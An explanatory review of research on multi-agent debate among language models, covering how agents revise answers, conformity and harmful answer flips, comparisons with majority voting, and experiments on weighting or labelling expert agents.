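# Designing AI debate protocols that weight expertise, discourage blind agreement and reward the checking of reasoning

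## How multi-agent debate works and what its critics want changed

Multi-agent debate is a way of getting one answer out of several language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Each model, or agent, answers the same question, reads the others' answers and reasoning, and revises over one or more rounds, after which the group settles on a single answer. The agents can be different models or copies of one model; copies still give different answers, because a language model chooses its words partly at random. The method needs only prompts, no retraining, and the hope behind it is that one agent will catch another's mistake. (The word "debate" also covers an older proposal in which models argue before a judge, a model or person who does not argue but decides who is right.)

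*Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 141 studies and found that most follow a default design in which every agent sees the full text of every other agent's response and a vote decides the outcome. Researchers adopted this default, plain debate, mostly by convention and seldom compared it with alternatives. Its results have been mixed. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) found that agents in plain debate often abandon correct answers, and it outlined three changes that might prevent this.

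### The plain procedure

The standard version comes from Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*. They mostly used three copies of ChatGPT and two rounds:

1. Each agent answers the question alone and explains its reasoning.
2. Each agent receives the others' full responses, with an instruction to use them as additional advice and give an updated answer.
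3. Step 2 repeats for as many rounds as the designer has chosen.
4. The most common answer at the end becomes the group's answer.

In notation, there are $N$ agents and a question $q$. In round $t$, agent $i$ writes a response $r_i^t$, which contains its reasoning and an answer $a_i^t$:

$$r_i^1 \sim M_i(q)$$

$$r_i^t \sim M_i\big(q,\; r_i^{t-1},\; \{r_j^{t-1}\}_{j \neq i}\big) \quad \text{for } t = 2,\dots,T$$

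$$\hat{a} = V(a_1^T,\dots,a_N^T)$$

Here $M_i$ is the model behind agent $i$, and $\sim$ means that its output is a random draw. The middle line is the update step. $V$ is the aggregation rule, which turns the agents' answers into one group answer; in plain debate it is a majority vote. The whole procedure generates $N \times T$ responses. With $T = 1$ it is just a vote among independent answers, and *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) uses this case to separate the effect of talking from the effect of voting. Du and colleagues count the independent answers as round 1, while Choi and colleagues and Wynn and colleagues count them as round 0, so "two rounds" means two passes in Du's paper and three in the others.

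A problem from Du and colleagues shows the procedure working. Two agents calculate the total number of gems in a chest that holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One agent correctly answers 595. The other sets up the wrong equation and gets 225. After reading the correct solution, it recalculates and gets 560, and a round later it drops its own working and agrees on 595.

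The same steps can also destroy a correct answer. Take an arithmetic question from the same paper, 12 + 15 × 21 + 0 − 3 × 27, whose answer is 246, and imagine three agents who respond like this:

| Round | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 246 | 246 | 15,228 | 246 |
| 2 | 246 | 15,228 | 15,228 | 15,228 |
| 3 | 15,228 | 15,228 | 15,228 | 15,228 |

Agent C claims that an expression without brackets is evaluated strictly from left to right. That is false, because multiplication comes first, but B accepts it. A, now outnumbered, notes that the others agree and joins them. The group unanimously gives the wrong answer, although a vote after round 1 would have produced the right one.

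A harmful flip is a change from a correct answer to an incorrect one, and a helpful flip is the reverse. A and B both made harmful flips. A conformed, adopting an answer because others held it rather than because of the reasons they gave. B instead fell for a bad argument from the only agent that held the wrong answer. A penalty on following the group might have prevented A's flip but would not have prevented B's. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with whomever it is addressing at the expense of accuracy, can contribute to either flip. Researchers often trace it to the training that makes chatbots helpful, in which people rate a model's replies and the model learns to produce what they prefer.

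### Where a designer can intervene

Tillmann (2025), in *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving*, treats the agents' profiles, who sees whose output, the instructions and the decision rule as separate design choices. Training, which happens before any debate starts, is a fifth. Du, Li and colleagues (2024), in the conference version of their paper, varied several of these, which provides at least rough evidence that each matters.

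- Who takes part. Giving the agents different personas, such as doctor or mathematician, raised accuracy from 71.1% to 74.2% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects.
- What each agent sees. When agents saw only one another's final answers, without the reasoning, MMLU accuracy fell from 71.1% to 63.0%, about what a single agent scored alone (63.9%).
- What instructions it gets. Prompts that made agents hold on to their own answers longer slowed the group's convergence and improved the final result.
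- How the group counts answers. Besides the majority vote, Tillmann lists a judge and full consensus. A designer can also attach a competence weight to each agent, a number derived from evidence of its accuracy that sets how much its answer counts.
- What training rewards. A Llama model with chat training reached 100% consensus after debating MMLU questions, against 74.3% for a Llama model without it.

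These tests used about a hundred questions each, so differences of three or four points could easily be noise. The instruction result has some outside support, though. Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2023) found in *Should we be going MAD?* that debate systems as published did not reliably beat simpler prompting methods, but that adjusting how readily agents agree could make a system outperform every non-debate method in their comparison.

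### The three proposed changes

In their discussion section, Wynn and colleagues call for protocols that promote "critical evaluation over consensus". They suggest using confidence estimates or credibility scores to give expert agents more weight, penalising conformity that no argument supports, and rewarding agents for independently verifying claims and assessing the soundness of others' reasoning. The paper tests none of these suggestions. The one remedy it did test, a prompt promising agents a payoff for correct answers, did not significantly reduce harmful flips.

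Each proposal leaves a hard problem unsolved. Weighting by expertise requires evidence about which agents are likely to be right before anyone knows the answer. The easiest evidence to get is an agent's own stated confidence, but this is useful only if the agent is well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. About 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. When Du and colleagues asked their agents how confident they were, the agents reported high confidence in every answer, even when they contradicted one another.

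Penalising "unsupported" conformity is difficult because designers must decide what counts as support. In the treasure-chest problem, the agent that moved from 560 to 595 wrote only that it had reviewed the solutions and agreed with the other agent. Its reply was much like A's when A gave in during the arithmetic example, but this flip was helpful, and a penalty on all agreement would have punished it. Agreeable language is also a poor sign that an agent has changed its mind. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, had committees of recent models discuss opinion questions under friendly or hostile instructions. Friendly instructions produced strong agreement in 70.7–96.3% of replies and hostile ones in 9.5–19.3%, but in every configuration agents' initial and final choices matched in at least 92% of comparisons. Opinion questions have no correct answer, so these results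 can't show which tone works better, but they suggest that suppressing agreeable wording may change little besides the tone of a debate.

Rewarding verification needs some way to tell a good check from a bad one. In arithmetic an answer key will do; elsewhere the scorer may be another model, with errors of its own. Still, Choi and colleagues supply a theoretical reason to want agents that check. They model an agent's belief as a tally of support for each possible answer, to which every round adds the answers of its peers. Suppose the correct answer holds $\alpha$ of the agent's total tally $A$, and $c$ of $n$ incoming answers are correct. Belief in the correct answer then moves from

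$$\frac{\alpha}{A} \quad \text{to} \quad \frac{\alpha + c}{A + n}.$$

If each peer is right with probability $\alpha/A$, then $c$ is on average $n\alpha/A$, and the new belief is on average $\alpha/A$ again. The belief is therefore a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value equals its current value. Under this model, further rounds raise or lower individual agents' beliefs but don't make the average agent more likely to be right.

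Whether this result applies in practice depends on how closely real agents resemble the modelled ones, which only count answers and never look at the reasons behind them. If agents could tell sound arguments from unsound ones, correct answers would influence them more than incorrect ones, and the result would no longer hold. Choi and colleagues report gains over plain debate from interventions that bias agents' updates toward correct answers.

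### What a new design has to beat

An improvement over plain debate proves little, because plain debate often does worse than much simpler methods. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) showed this most clearly in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. They re-ran Du and colleagues' debate with the same prompts and three agents on all 1,319 test questions in GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. The original experiment had used 100 questions. They also ran a majority-vote baseline, which takes the most common answer among independent samples from the same model, with no exchange between them. A single answer was right 76.7% of the time.

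| Responses per question | Majority vote (%) | Plain debate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 82.5 | – |
| 6 | 85.3 | 83.2 |
| 9 | 88.2 | 83.0 |

A vote does better than debate when both use the same number of responses. Debate does slightly better than a vote among three samples, but it uses six or nine responses to do so. A redesign that added four points to plain debate at nine responses would reach 87.0%, which is still lower than the result from voting.

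This is the reason for an equal-compute baseline, a simpler method given the same number of model calls or tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write text) as the debate. The reported gain can depend heavily on the baseline. In the 2023 version of Du and colleagues' paper, debate scored 81.8% on arithmetic against 69.0% for a majority vote. In the 2024 version, the vote used six samples to match three agents over two rounds. It scored 75.0%, which cut the gain roughly in half. Even a comparison with equal numbers of responses may favor debate, since each agent must also read everything its peers wrote. According to *iMAD* (2025), most debate systems use three to five times as many tokens as a single agent.

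Later comparisons mostly agree with Huang and colleagues. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026), which covers 23 small models, three agents debating for three rounds beat a single agent by 3.3 points on GSM8K and 6.6 on MMLU, but had no advantage over a vote among nine independent samples. Choi and colleagues found that with five copies of the model Qwen2.5-7B, a vote among the opening answers averaged 76.9% over seven benchmarks, while plain debate averaged 73.8% at best and needed three times as many responses. The vote's whole lead came from the two mathematics benchmarks, and on the other five debate was level or slightly ahead. With Llama-3.1-8B, the vote won on five of the seven.

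Some evidence favors debate. Du and colleagues reported that ten agents debating for two rounds beat a vote among fifty samples on GSM8K, 89% to 85%, though they tested only 100 questions. In *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026), debate did slightly better than voting on average, with many wins and losses cancelling out. Qian cites work in which the method that wins on an equal budget depends on the size of that budget. So voting doesn't always win, but researchers who don't compare a new design with voting haven't shown that its debate contributes anything.

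Comparing debate with solitary self-correction tests whether the peers contribute at all. Asking a model to reconsider can change its answer even if nobody has argued with it, and Huang and colleagues found that the change is often for the worse. GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K questions fell from 95.5% to 89.0% after two rounds of reviewing its own work. To isolate the effect of peers, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, gave teams of ten identical agents the same revision prompt with and without the other agents' responses. Debate used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens as solitary revision and was no more accurate. Their models had 7 to 8 billion parameters, small by current standards, and the agents had no assigned roles, so the result may not apply to stronger or more varied teams.

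When a team combines different models, its results can also be compared with the best-member baseline, the accuracy of the strongest agent working alone. One of the mixed groups that Wynn and colleagues tested combined GPT-4o-mini with two copies of a weaker Llama model. Debate raised the group's GSM8K score from 88.4% to 92.8%, but GPT-4o-mini alone scored 93.2%. Debate had made up for the weaker models' votes, and a user would have done as well by asking GPT-4o-mini alone, with one response instead of nine.

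## Mixed groups of strong and weak models: how debate loses correct answers

Wynn and colleagues tested ten groups of three agents, and the group with GPT-4o-mini and two Llama agents was one of only two that clearly gained from debate on any task. The models differed widely in ability. Working alone, GPT-4o-mini answered 82.6% of MMLU questions correctly, Llama-3.1-8B 55.6% and Mistral-7B 34.0%. Three groups used copies of one model, six mixed two models, and one used all three. The agents answered once and then revised their answers twice.

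Every group answered 100 questions from each of three tests: MMLU, GSM8K and CommonsenseQA (a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge). Wynn and colleagues repeated the experiment with five random seeds. The ± figures below are standard errors, which estimate how much an average would typically vary between repeats of the experiment. The last column shows each change divided by its standard error.

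| Group | Task | Vote before debate (%) | Vote after debate (%) | Change | Change in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 Llama, 1 Mistral | CommonsenseQA | 58.2 ± 3.8 | 50.2 ± 3.9 | −8.0 | 1.5 |
| 2 Llama, 1 Mistral | MMLU | 51.8 ± 2.2 | 43.6 ± 1.9 | −8.2 | 2.8 |
| 2 Llama, 1 Mistral | GSM8K | 82.6 ± 2.1 | 75.8 ± 1.9 | −6.8 | 2.4 |
| 1 Llama, 2 Mistral | MMLU | 40.0 ± 2.1 | 28.0 ± 1.2 | −12.0 | 5.0 |
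| 1 GPT, 2 Mistral | MMLU | 65.8 ± 2.9 | 58.8 ± 1.2 | −7.0 | 2.2 |
| 2 GPT, 1 Mistral | MMLU | 82.8 ± 2.7 | 80.8 ± 2.8 | −2.0 | 0.5 |
| 1 GPT, 2 Llama | GSM8K | 88.4 ± 1.3 | 92.8 ± 1.7 | +4.4 | 2.1 |
| One of each | GSM8K | 86.8 ± 0.9 | 90.2 ± 1.2 | +3.4 | 2.3 |

Debate lowered the group's score in 21 of the 30 comparisons, but many of the changes are small relative to the noise. The difference between two independent averages with standard errors $s_1$ and $s_2$ has a standard error of $\sqrt{s_1^2+s_2^2}$. For two Llamas and a Mistral on CommonsenseQA, this is 5.4 points, so a drop of eight points could be chance. Seven of the 30 changes exceed the usual threshold of two standard errors. Five are losses, all in groups that include Mistral, and two are gains, both on GSM8K. (The scores before and after debate come from the same runs, so a question-by-question comparison might find more significant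 changes.) All ten groups lost accuracy on CommonsenseQA, though no single change there exceeds the threshold. Ten losses out of ten are unlikely to be chance, even though the groups share models and so aren't ten independent experiments.

Wynn and colleagues claim that debate can do harm even when strong models outnumber weak ones. Their evidence is the group of two Llamas and one Mistral, which lost 6.8 to 8.2 points on every task. The groups with two copies of GPT-4o-mini and one weaker agent don't support the claim, because all six of their changes were within the noise.

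Only one of the mixed groups' 21 results after debate was higher than the score of the group's strongest model alone. Two GPTs and a Llama reached 94.6% on GSM8K, against 93.2% for their strongest model, a difference well within the margin of error. The largest shortfall was on MMLU, where one Llama with two Mistrals scored 28.0% after debate, against 55.6% for Llama alone. GPT-4o-mini with two Mistrals had almost as large a shortfall on the same test. GPT-4o-mini alone scored 82.6%. An unweighted vote among the three opening answers lowered the score by about 17 points, to 65.8%, and debate lowered it by another seven, to 58.8%.

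*M3MAD-Bench* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026), a larger comparison, also supports this. It tested plain debate in teams that mixed models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and in teams that used one model throughout. On three text benchmarks, the mixed teams averaged 72.9%, the same as the best single-model teams, while the worst single-model teams averaged 63.6%. Mixing models therefore reduced the risk of choosing a bad model but didn't improve on using the best one.

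### The payoff prompt

Wynn and colleagues also found that individual agents switched from correct to incorrect answers more often than the reverse. An agent was most likely to abandon a correct answer when no peer shared it. The rate of these harmful switches varied a lot by model and task. On GSM8K, Llama made them far more often than GPT-4o-mini or Mistral, so a model's weakness doesn't by itself predict how readily it abandons a correct answer.

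They suspected sycophancy towards other agents and borrowed a remedy from political science. Survey respondents give less partisan answers to factual questions when researchers pay them for being right. Wynn and colleagues therefore told each agent that it would receive a payoff

$$p = \mathbb{1}[X = Y],$$

which is 1 if its answer $X$ matches the true answer $Y$ and 0 if it doesn't, and that its goal was to maximise its total payoff. The instruction for each later round repeated the point. Harmful flips did not fall significantly, however many peers agreed with the agent, and in many cases they became more common.

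An agent can't use the payoff described in the prompt, and the prompt doesn't change its training. The habit of agreeing may be too deeply trained for a sentence in the prompt to override. But the agents may also have been trying to answer correctly all along, and adopted their peers' answer because they judged it more likely to be right. In that case, a payoff for correctness gives them no reason to act differently. It may even encourage deference, since the majority is often right.

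Telling an agent to care about the truth does not help it work out which of two arguments is sound. Bertalanič and Fortuna's revision prompt asked agents to evaluate their peers' reasoning carefully and warned that the peers "may be wrong", but the agents did no better than agents that revised alone. Prompting may still help. Smit and colleagues improved debate by adjusting how readily agents agree, and telling agents to disagree is a more specific instruction than promising them payment. But a designer who relies on wording should measure whether it changes which answers agents give up, because an instruction can leave their behavior unchanged.

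### When changing one's answer is reasonable

An agent can give up a correct answer for reasons other than conformity. If two competent colleagues both get a different result from yours, you should doubt your own, even though it will sometimes be right. How much you should doubt it depends on how good the colleagues are.

Suppose a question has $k$ options. An agent is right with probability $p$, and its two peers, each right with probability $r$, agree on a different answer. Assume that the three make their errors independently and spread them evenly over the wrong options. The odds that the agent's answer is correct, as opposed to its peers' answer, are then

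$$\frac{\omega(p)}{\omega(r)^2}, \qquad \text{where } \omega(x) = \frac{(k-1)\,x}{1-x}.$$

Here $\omega(x)$ is how many times more likely an agent with accuracy $x$ is to pick the correct option than any particular wrong one. MMLU has four options, so Wynn and colleagues' scores give $\omega = 14.2$ for GPT-4o-mini, 3.8 for Llama and 1.5 for Mistral. If two Mistral agents agree on a different answer from GPT-4o-mini's, the odds are about six to one in GPT-4o-mini's favor, and it should keep its answer. If two Llama agents do so, the odds are roughly even. If two other copies of GPT-4o-mini do so, the odds are fourteen to one against it, and it should switch.

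An agent should therefore react in opposite ways to the same disagreement, depending on which models disagree with it. This holds even though real models share many errors, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than the formula implies. The agents in the experiment had little chance of reacting correctly, because their prompt attributed the responses to "other agents" without saying which model had written each one. An agent that assumed its peers were as good as itself would reasonably defer to two Mistrals and give up a correct answer.

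The direction of the flips also can't show whether agents are conforming or weighing the votes sensibly. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026), seven models gave verdicts and then saw one another's votes, and 260 of 270 changes of verdict went towards the majority of the peers. Agents would mostly move towards the majority in either case. To find out what the peers contributed, a researcher has to know what the agent would have done without them.

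### What agents do when no peer is present

Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, ran that control. Five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. On 1,040 questions where the copies disagreed, each copy then reconsidered its answer in three separate runs, starting from the same opening answer each time. It worked alone in one run, saw the other copies' answers in another, and saw their answers and reasoning in the third.

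| Condition | Agents that changed their answer (%) | Individual accuracy (%) | Majority-vote accuracy (%) | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening answers | – | 36.9 | 76.2 | 3,500 |
| Reconsidering alone | 37.0 | 42.2 | 77.4 | 4,469 |
| Seeing peers' answers | 46.9 | 44.5 | 77.2 | 4,522 |
| Seeing answers and reasoning | 50.6 | 45.9 | 77.4 | 7,019 |

The first two columns of percentages cover only the questions with disagreement, while the last two columns cover all 4,900.

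More than a third of the agents changed their answer when they reconsidered it alone. Hao and colleagues therefore count a change as "strict conformity" only if the agent kept its answer when reconsidering alone and then adopted a peer's answer after seeing answers without reasons. Agents changed their answer 2,436 times after seeing only their peers' answers, and 960 of those changes qualify. Counting all 2,436 as conformity would have overstated it by a factor of two and a half. The 960 are still a substantial share, 29.3%, of the agents that had kept their answer when reconsidering alone.

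Strict conformity also helped about as often as it did harm. Of the 960 changes, 295 were harmful, 349 were helpful, and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another. These raw counts depend on which answers an agent's peers gave, because an agent can't copy a correct answer that none of them gave. Among agents that started wrong and held firm on their own, 49% had no correct peer. Hao and colleagues adjusted for this by comparing agents whose opening answers had equal support among their peers. After seeing only answers, about 24% of the agents that started right moved to a wrong one, while 33% of those that started wrong and had a correct peer moved to the right one. The agents therefore did somewhat better than they would have by blindly following the crowd.

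Full debate gave the group no net gain in accuracy over solitary reconsideration. It turned 107 wrong majority answers into correct ones and 107 correct ones into wrong ones, and used 57% more tokens. Models also differ greatly in how often they change their answers when reconsidering alone. On the same benchmark, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12% of its answers and Qwen3-Plus changed 74%. The number of answers one model changes is therefore a poor guide to conformity in another. Wynn and colleagues report such counts without a solitary control, so their figures mix conformity with plain instability.

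### Relevant and irrelevant reasoning

Bertalanič and Fortuna compared debate and solitary revision (self-correction) with a third condition, which tests whether the content of the exchange matters. In this condition, each agent read coherent reasoning about different problems, which lengthened the prompt without adding any argument about the question. Agents revised their answers twice under every condition.

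They used GSM-Hard, which puts larger and odder numbers into GSM8K problems, and a selection of difficult MMLU subjects. All figures are percentages correct.

| Test | Model | One agent, one answer | Debate | Self-correction | Unrelated reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard | Qwen2.5-7B | 25.6 | 58.8 | 61.0 | 63.2 |
| GSM-Hard | Ministral-3-8B | 24.7 | 20.7 | 48.3 | 31.3 |
| GSM-Hard | Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7 | 39.3 | 41.0 | 40.3 |
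| Hard MMLU | Qwen2.5-7B | 57.3 | 60.7 | 66.7 | 65.0 |
| Hard MMLU | Ministral-3-8B | 53.7 | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 |
| Hard MMLU | Llama-3.1-8B | 46.0 | 45.0 | 47.7 | 43.7 |

Qwen scored higher on GSM-Hard when it read about other problems than when it read about the one it was solving. This is the most reliable row because it covers 1,017 questions, while each of the others covers 100. The comparison shows that most of Qwen's rise from 25.6% had little to do with peers discussing the question. It doesn't show that arguments are worthless, because, as Bertalanič and Fortuna caution, solutions to other problems may contain useful patterns of calculation.

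Self-correction did much better here than in Huang and colleagues' experiments, where it lowered accuracy. One likely reason is that the opening prompt allowed at most four lines of working, so a second attempt gave the model more room to calculate. The self-correction scores also come from a vote among ten agents.

Debate uses more tokens than self-correction because the models have more to read. On GSM-Hard, the Qwen team wrote about 2,400 tokens per question under either method, but it read 15,812 under debate and 3,060 under self-correction. In total, debate used 3.4 times as many tokens as self-correction for this team, the highest ratio in the study.

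Ministral's collapse on GSM-Hard is a different kind of failure from conformity. Agents with a correct answer abandoned it 70% of the time after reading their peers' answers, but agreement within the team was lower under debate (42%) than under self-correction (55%). Copying the majority would have raised it. Irrelevant text did much of the same damage, since accuracy dropped from 48.3% to 31.3% when the agents read about other problems. Long prompts alone seem to have made this model less accurate. In 56 of the 100 cases where self-correction produced the right group answer and debate didn't, most of the agents that gave an opening answer had been right, so a majority vote at the start would have answered those questions correctly.

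Bertalanič and Fortuna report "modal sycophancy" of up to 85.5% in their main experiments. Captions in their appendix define this as the share of all agents whose answer matches the most common one, whether or not they changed their answer. The figure can therefore overstate how often agents drop their own reasoning for the most common peer answer, which is how the paper describes the measure. A team that was unanimously right from the start would score 100%. Qwen3-8B-think, a model trained to reason at length, scored between 93.8% and 97.4% while changing at most 6.1% of its answers.

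Their "oracle gap" has a similar problem, because a large gap could mean that the team discarded either knowledge or a lucky guess. The gap is the difference between how often at least one agent has the correct answer and how often the team does. With four options, ten agents guessing at random would include a correct answer 94% of the time. Llama's gap reached 24.3 points on the hard MMLU questions, and was even larger under self-correction, at 41.7 points.

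Debate beat self-correction, in which models revise without reading one another's answers, in a few cases. A team of five Llamas and five Ministrals scored 62.0% on GSM-Hard under debate and 50.0% under self-correction. Debate teams made up of only one of the two models scored far lower than the mixed team. On the MMLU questions, the mixed team did worse under debate than under self-correction. Qwen3-8B-think scored 90.0% on hard MMLU under debate and 87.0% under self-correction. Each task had only 100 questions, so the three-point gain could be noise. The 12-point gain is less likely to be noise, but nobody has explained why it appeared for that pair of models on that task alone.

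### Whether weak models can tell a good argument from a bad one

Figures from Hao and colleagues suggest that seeing their peers' reasoning did not help GPT-4o agents to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. When agents saw reasoning as well as answers, the adjusted rate of helpful adoption rose from 33% to 40% and the rate of harmful adoption rose from 24% to 32%, so the gap between the two barely changed. Among the 487 agents that resisted their peers' bare answers but gave way when shown the reasoning, 146 made a helpful flip and 166 a harmful one.

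Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, tested stronger and weaker models on puzzles with a provable solution. Each puzzle has four to nine characters, and the agents must use the characters' statements to work out whether each one is a knight, a knave or a spy. Knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie and spies may do either. Three agents each propose a full solution, then discuss the characters one at a time and may revise their view of each after hearing the arguments. A majority vote on each character gives the group's answer, with GPT-5 breaking ties.

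Agents that began a discussion in a correct majority ended it with the correct answer more than 97% of the time. When an agent and most of its group began with the same wrong answer, gemini-2.5-flash ended with the correct one in 34.4% of cases, gpt-5-mini in 30.0%, and the weaker gemini-2.5-flash-lite in only 3.6%. Wu and colleagues also had another model rate the soundness of each argument. Agents that followed highly rated arguments reached the correct answer over 90% of the time. When gpt-5-mini supplied a highly rated argument on the eight-character puzzles, its teammates reached the correct answer 80% of the time, compared with 93% for teammates of the weaker gpt-4.1-mini. A strong model's teammates tend to be weaker than it is, and Wu and colleagues infer that weak models cannot judge the quality of an argument.

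That explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. If no peer offered a good argument, a model that can't solve the puzzle would rarely correct a shared mistake, even if it assessed arguments well. The soundness ratings are also partly circular, because a rater that can solve the puzzle will tend to give high marks to arguments that lead to the right answer. A cleaner test would give the same agent a valid argument for one answer and an invalid argument for another, then record which one it accepts.

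Debate improved results more on these puzzles than in any other experiment here. The share that groups solved completely rose from 17% to 69% on puzzles with four characters, and from 3% to 36% on those with eight. Discussion may be most useful on problems like these, where an agent can check logical consistency for itself, step by step. But the procedure also gave each agent a fresh attempt at every character, and Wu and colleagues did not test agents going through the characters alone. Given the results of Hao and of Bertalanič and Fortuna, we can't assume that the arguments produced the whole gain. Starting ability remained the best predictor of a group's final accuracy, while showing agents one another's confidence or adding a second pass made no significant difference.

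### Which change each failure calls for

Li and colleagues took 100 questions that debating teams had got wrong and sorted them by hand. In 65, the agents had reinforced one another's mistakes, which the paper calls collective delusion. In 17, a correct answer appeared during the debate but the aggregation rule failed to select it. In the other 18, either correct agents gave in to a wrong consensus or the debate deteriorated through repetition or broken formatting.

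On this count, conformity by a correct agent explains at most 18% of failures. That seems hard to reconcile with Wynn and colleagues' emphasis on it, but the two papers count different things. Wynn and colleagues look for correct answers that were lost during debate, while Li and colleagues start from all wrong answers, including those to questions that no agent would have solved under any procedure. Li and colleagues' percentages therefore describe the errors left to fix and don't measure how much harm debate did.

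Rewarding agreement less is the obvious remedy when a correct agent gives in without being offered a reason, but it can also discourage agents from adopting correct answers. Hao and colleagues tested an intervention that made agents less likely to adopt their peers' answers, whether or not those answers were right. It suppressed helpful and harmful adoption alike, with no detectable gain in accuracy. A useful penalty would have to fall mainly on harmful changes of answer, so it would need some evidence about whether the peers' answer was worth adopting.

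When agents reinforce each other's errors, someone has to check the reasoning and find the faulty step. If all the agents share a mistake, no set of weights can produce the right answer, and an agent that doesn't follow its peers just keeps its own wrong one. Checking is also needed when a correct agent accepts a bad argument from a minority, as agent B did in the arithmetic example. Rewarding agents for checking can only help if they are able to do it, and the evidence from GPT-4o and the logic puzzles gives reason to doubt that many of them are without further training. Choi and colleagues' martingale model describes the extreme case, in which agents count answers and ignore the reasons.

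None of the three proposed changes addresses what happened to Ministral on GSM-Hard. An agent that loses track of the problem in a long prompt should get a shorter prompt or revise its answer without seeing the other agents' responses.

Weighting by expertise helps when a correct answer survives the discussion but loses the vote. It might also prevent some harmful flips, since an agent that knew how reliable its peers were could do an odds calculation like the one above and keep its answer when two Mistrals disagree. In the group that fell to 58.8% on MMLU, giving GPT-4o-mini all the weight would have recovered 24 points, but only to 82.6%, GPT-4o-mini's score on its own. To beat that score, the weights would have to favor a Mistral on the questions it gets right and GPT-4o-mini gets wrong.

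## Telling a team which member is the expert

The agents in Wynn and colleagues' experiments didn't know which model had written each response. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) tested telling teams which member was best, and concluded that they fail to match that member even when they know who it is. The experiments support this conclusion well for one kind of task, but much less well for the benchmark questions, which supply the paper's headline figures.

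### How the experiment plants an expert

Each team has four agents, who follow a looser version of plain debate. They first answer alone, then share their answers with the group and talk for four rounds, speaking in random order and seeing the whole conversation so far. Afterwards each agent gives a final answer separately, and a majority vote decides the team's answer. No agent has a special role or an extra vote.

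Three of the tasks come from research on human teams. In NASA Moon Survival, the team has crash-landed on the moon and must rank 15 items by importance for survival. Lost at Sea is the same exercise after a fire on a yacht. NASA and the US Coast Guard supplied the reference rankings. In Student Body President, the team ranks four election candidates using positive, neutral and negative notes about them. The notes that every agent holds point to the wrong ranking. To find the right one, the team must also use notes that only some agents hold.

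The score is the team's ranking error,

$$E = \sum_i |r_i - r_i^*|,$$

where $r_i$ is the position the team gives to item $i$ and $r_i^*$ is its position in the reference ranking. Lower is better. A random order would have an average error of about 75 with 15 items and 5 with four candidates.

The agents in these tasks run on Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, two small models from 2024, so none starts out as an expert. Pappu and colleagues make one agent the expert by giving it the official reasoning about every item or, in the election task, all the hidden notes. In a second version, they divide the same information among the four agents. Some teams receive a message (the "label") naming the agent or agents with special knowledge, and the others have to work out who has it.

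### Finding the expert and using the expert

A team can waste its expert's knowledge by not realising who the expert is, or by knowing and still not following that agent's advice. Pappu and colleagues separate the two failures by subtraction:

$$\text{identification gap} = E_{\text{no label}} - E_{\text{label}}$$

$$\text{leveraging gap} = E_{\text{label}} - E_{\text{expert}}$$

Here $E_{\text{expert}}$ is the error of the expert working alone. A large identification gap means that naming the expert helps. A large leveraging gap means that the team does much worse than the expert even when it knows who the expert is.

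The label was not subtle. When one agent held all the knowledge, the message told the team to adopt that agent's complete ranking as a baseline, to change an item only for a clear reason, and to avoid "compromising or averaging". These are the average errors:

| Task | Who has the knowledge | Team without label | Team with label | Expert alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA Moon Survival | One agent | 25.08 | 25.35 | 14.76 |
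| Lost at Sea | One agent | 31.83 | 30.59 | 20.00 |
| Student Body President | One agent | 6.13 | 4.57 | 2.53 |
| NASA Moon Survival | Divided among four | 30.10 | 29.43 | 15.87 |
| Lost at Sea | Divided among four | 30.93 | 29.50 | 21.40 |
| Student Body President | Divided among four | 5.03 | 3.80 | 2.60 |

On the moon task with a single expert, the identification gap is −0.3 and the leveraging gap is 10.6. On Lost at Sea, they are 1.2 and 10.6. Telling teams who the expert was made almost no difference on either task, and the teams stayed far behind the expert. The small identification gaps could mean that teams without the label had already spotted the expert, but they could also mean that agents didn't know who the expert was and ignored the label when they got one.

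Pappu and colleagues tested whether a long conversation lowers performance whoever takes part by giving all four agents the full expert information. Their average error on the moon task was 16.2, close to the single expert's 15.0, and they did slightly better than a single expert on the other two tasks. Each combination of models was repeated only three times, but the difference from 25.35 is too large to blame on noise. Discussion is harmless when everyone has the same knowledge but lowers performance when one agent knows more than the rest.

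### Where the label did help

The label helped in Student Body President, most of all when each agent held the hidden notes on one candidate. The team's error fell from 5.03 to 3.80, against 2.60 for the expert. Pappu and colleagues report the team's extra error as a percentage of the expert's, which fell from 66.0% to 17.3%. The second figure has a standard error of 17.7 points, so on this measure the teams with a label can't be distinguished from the expert. The average errors in the table imply a proportionally smaller improvement, from 93% to 46%, which still halves the gap. The paper's percentages probably average a separate ratio for each run, and such ratios are unstable when the expert's error is close to zero.

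One possible explanation, which nobody has tested directly, is that agents have no prior opinions about fictional candidates, so their own beliefs don't compete with the answer they get from the expert labeled for each one. A language model does have opinions about what people need on the moon, and when the researchers divided the knowledge in that task, the label lowered the error by less than a point. The single-expert version of the election task also fits this explanation. The shared notes favor the wrong candidates, so without a label the team's error was 6.13, worse than that of a random order. With a label, it fell to 4.57.

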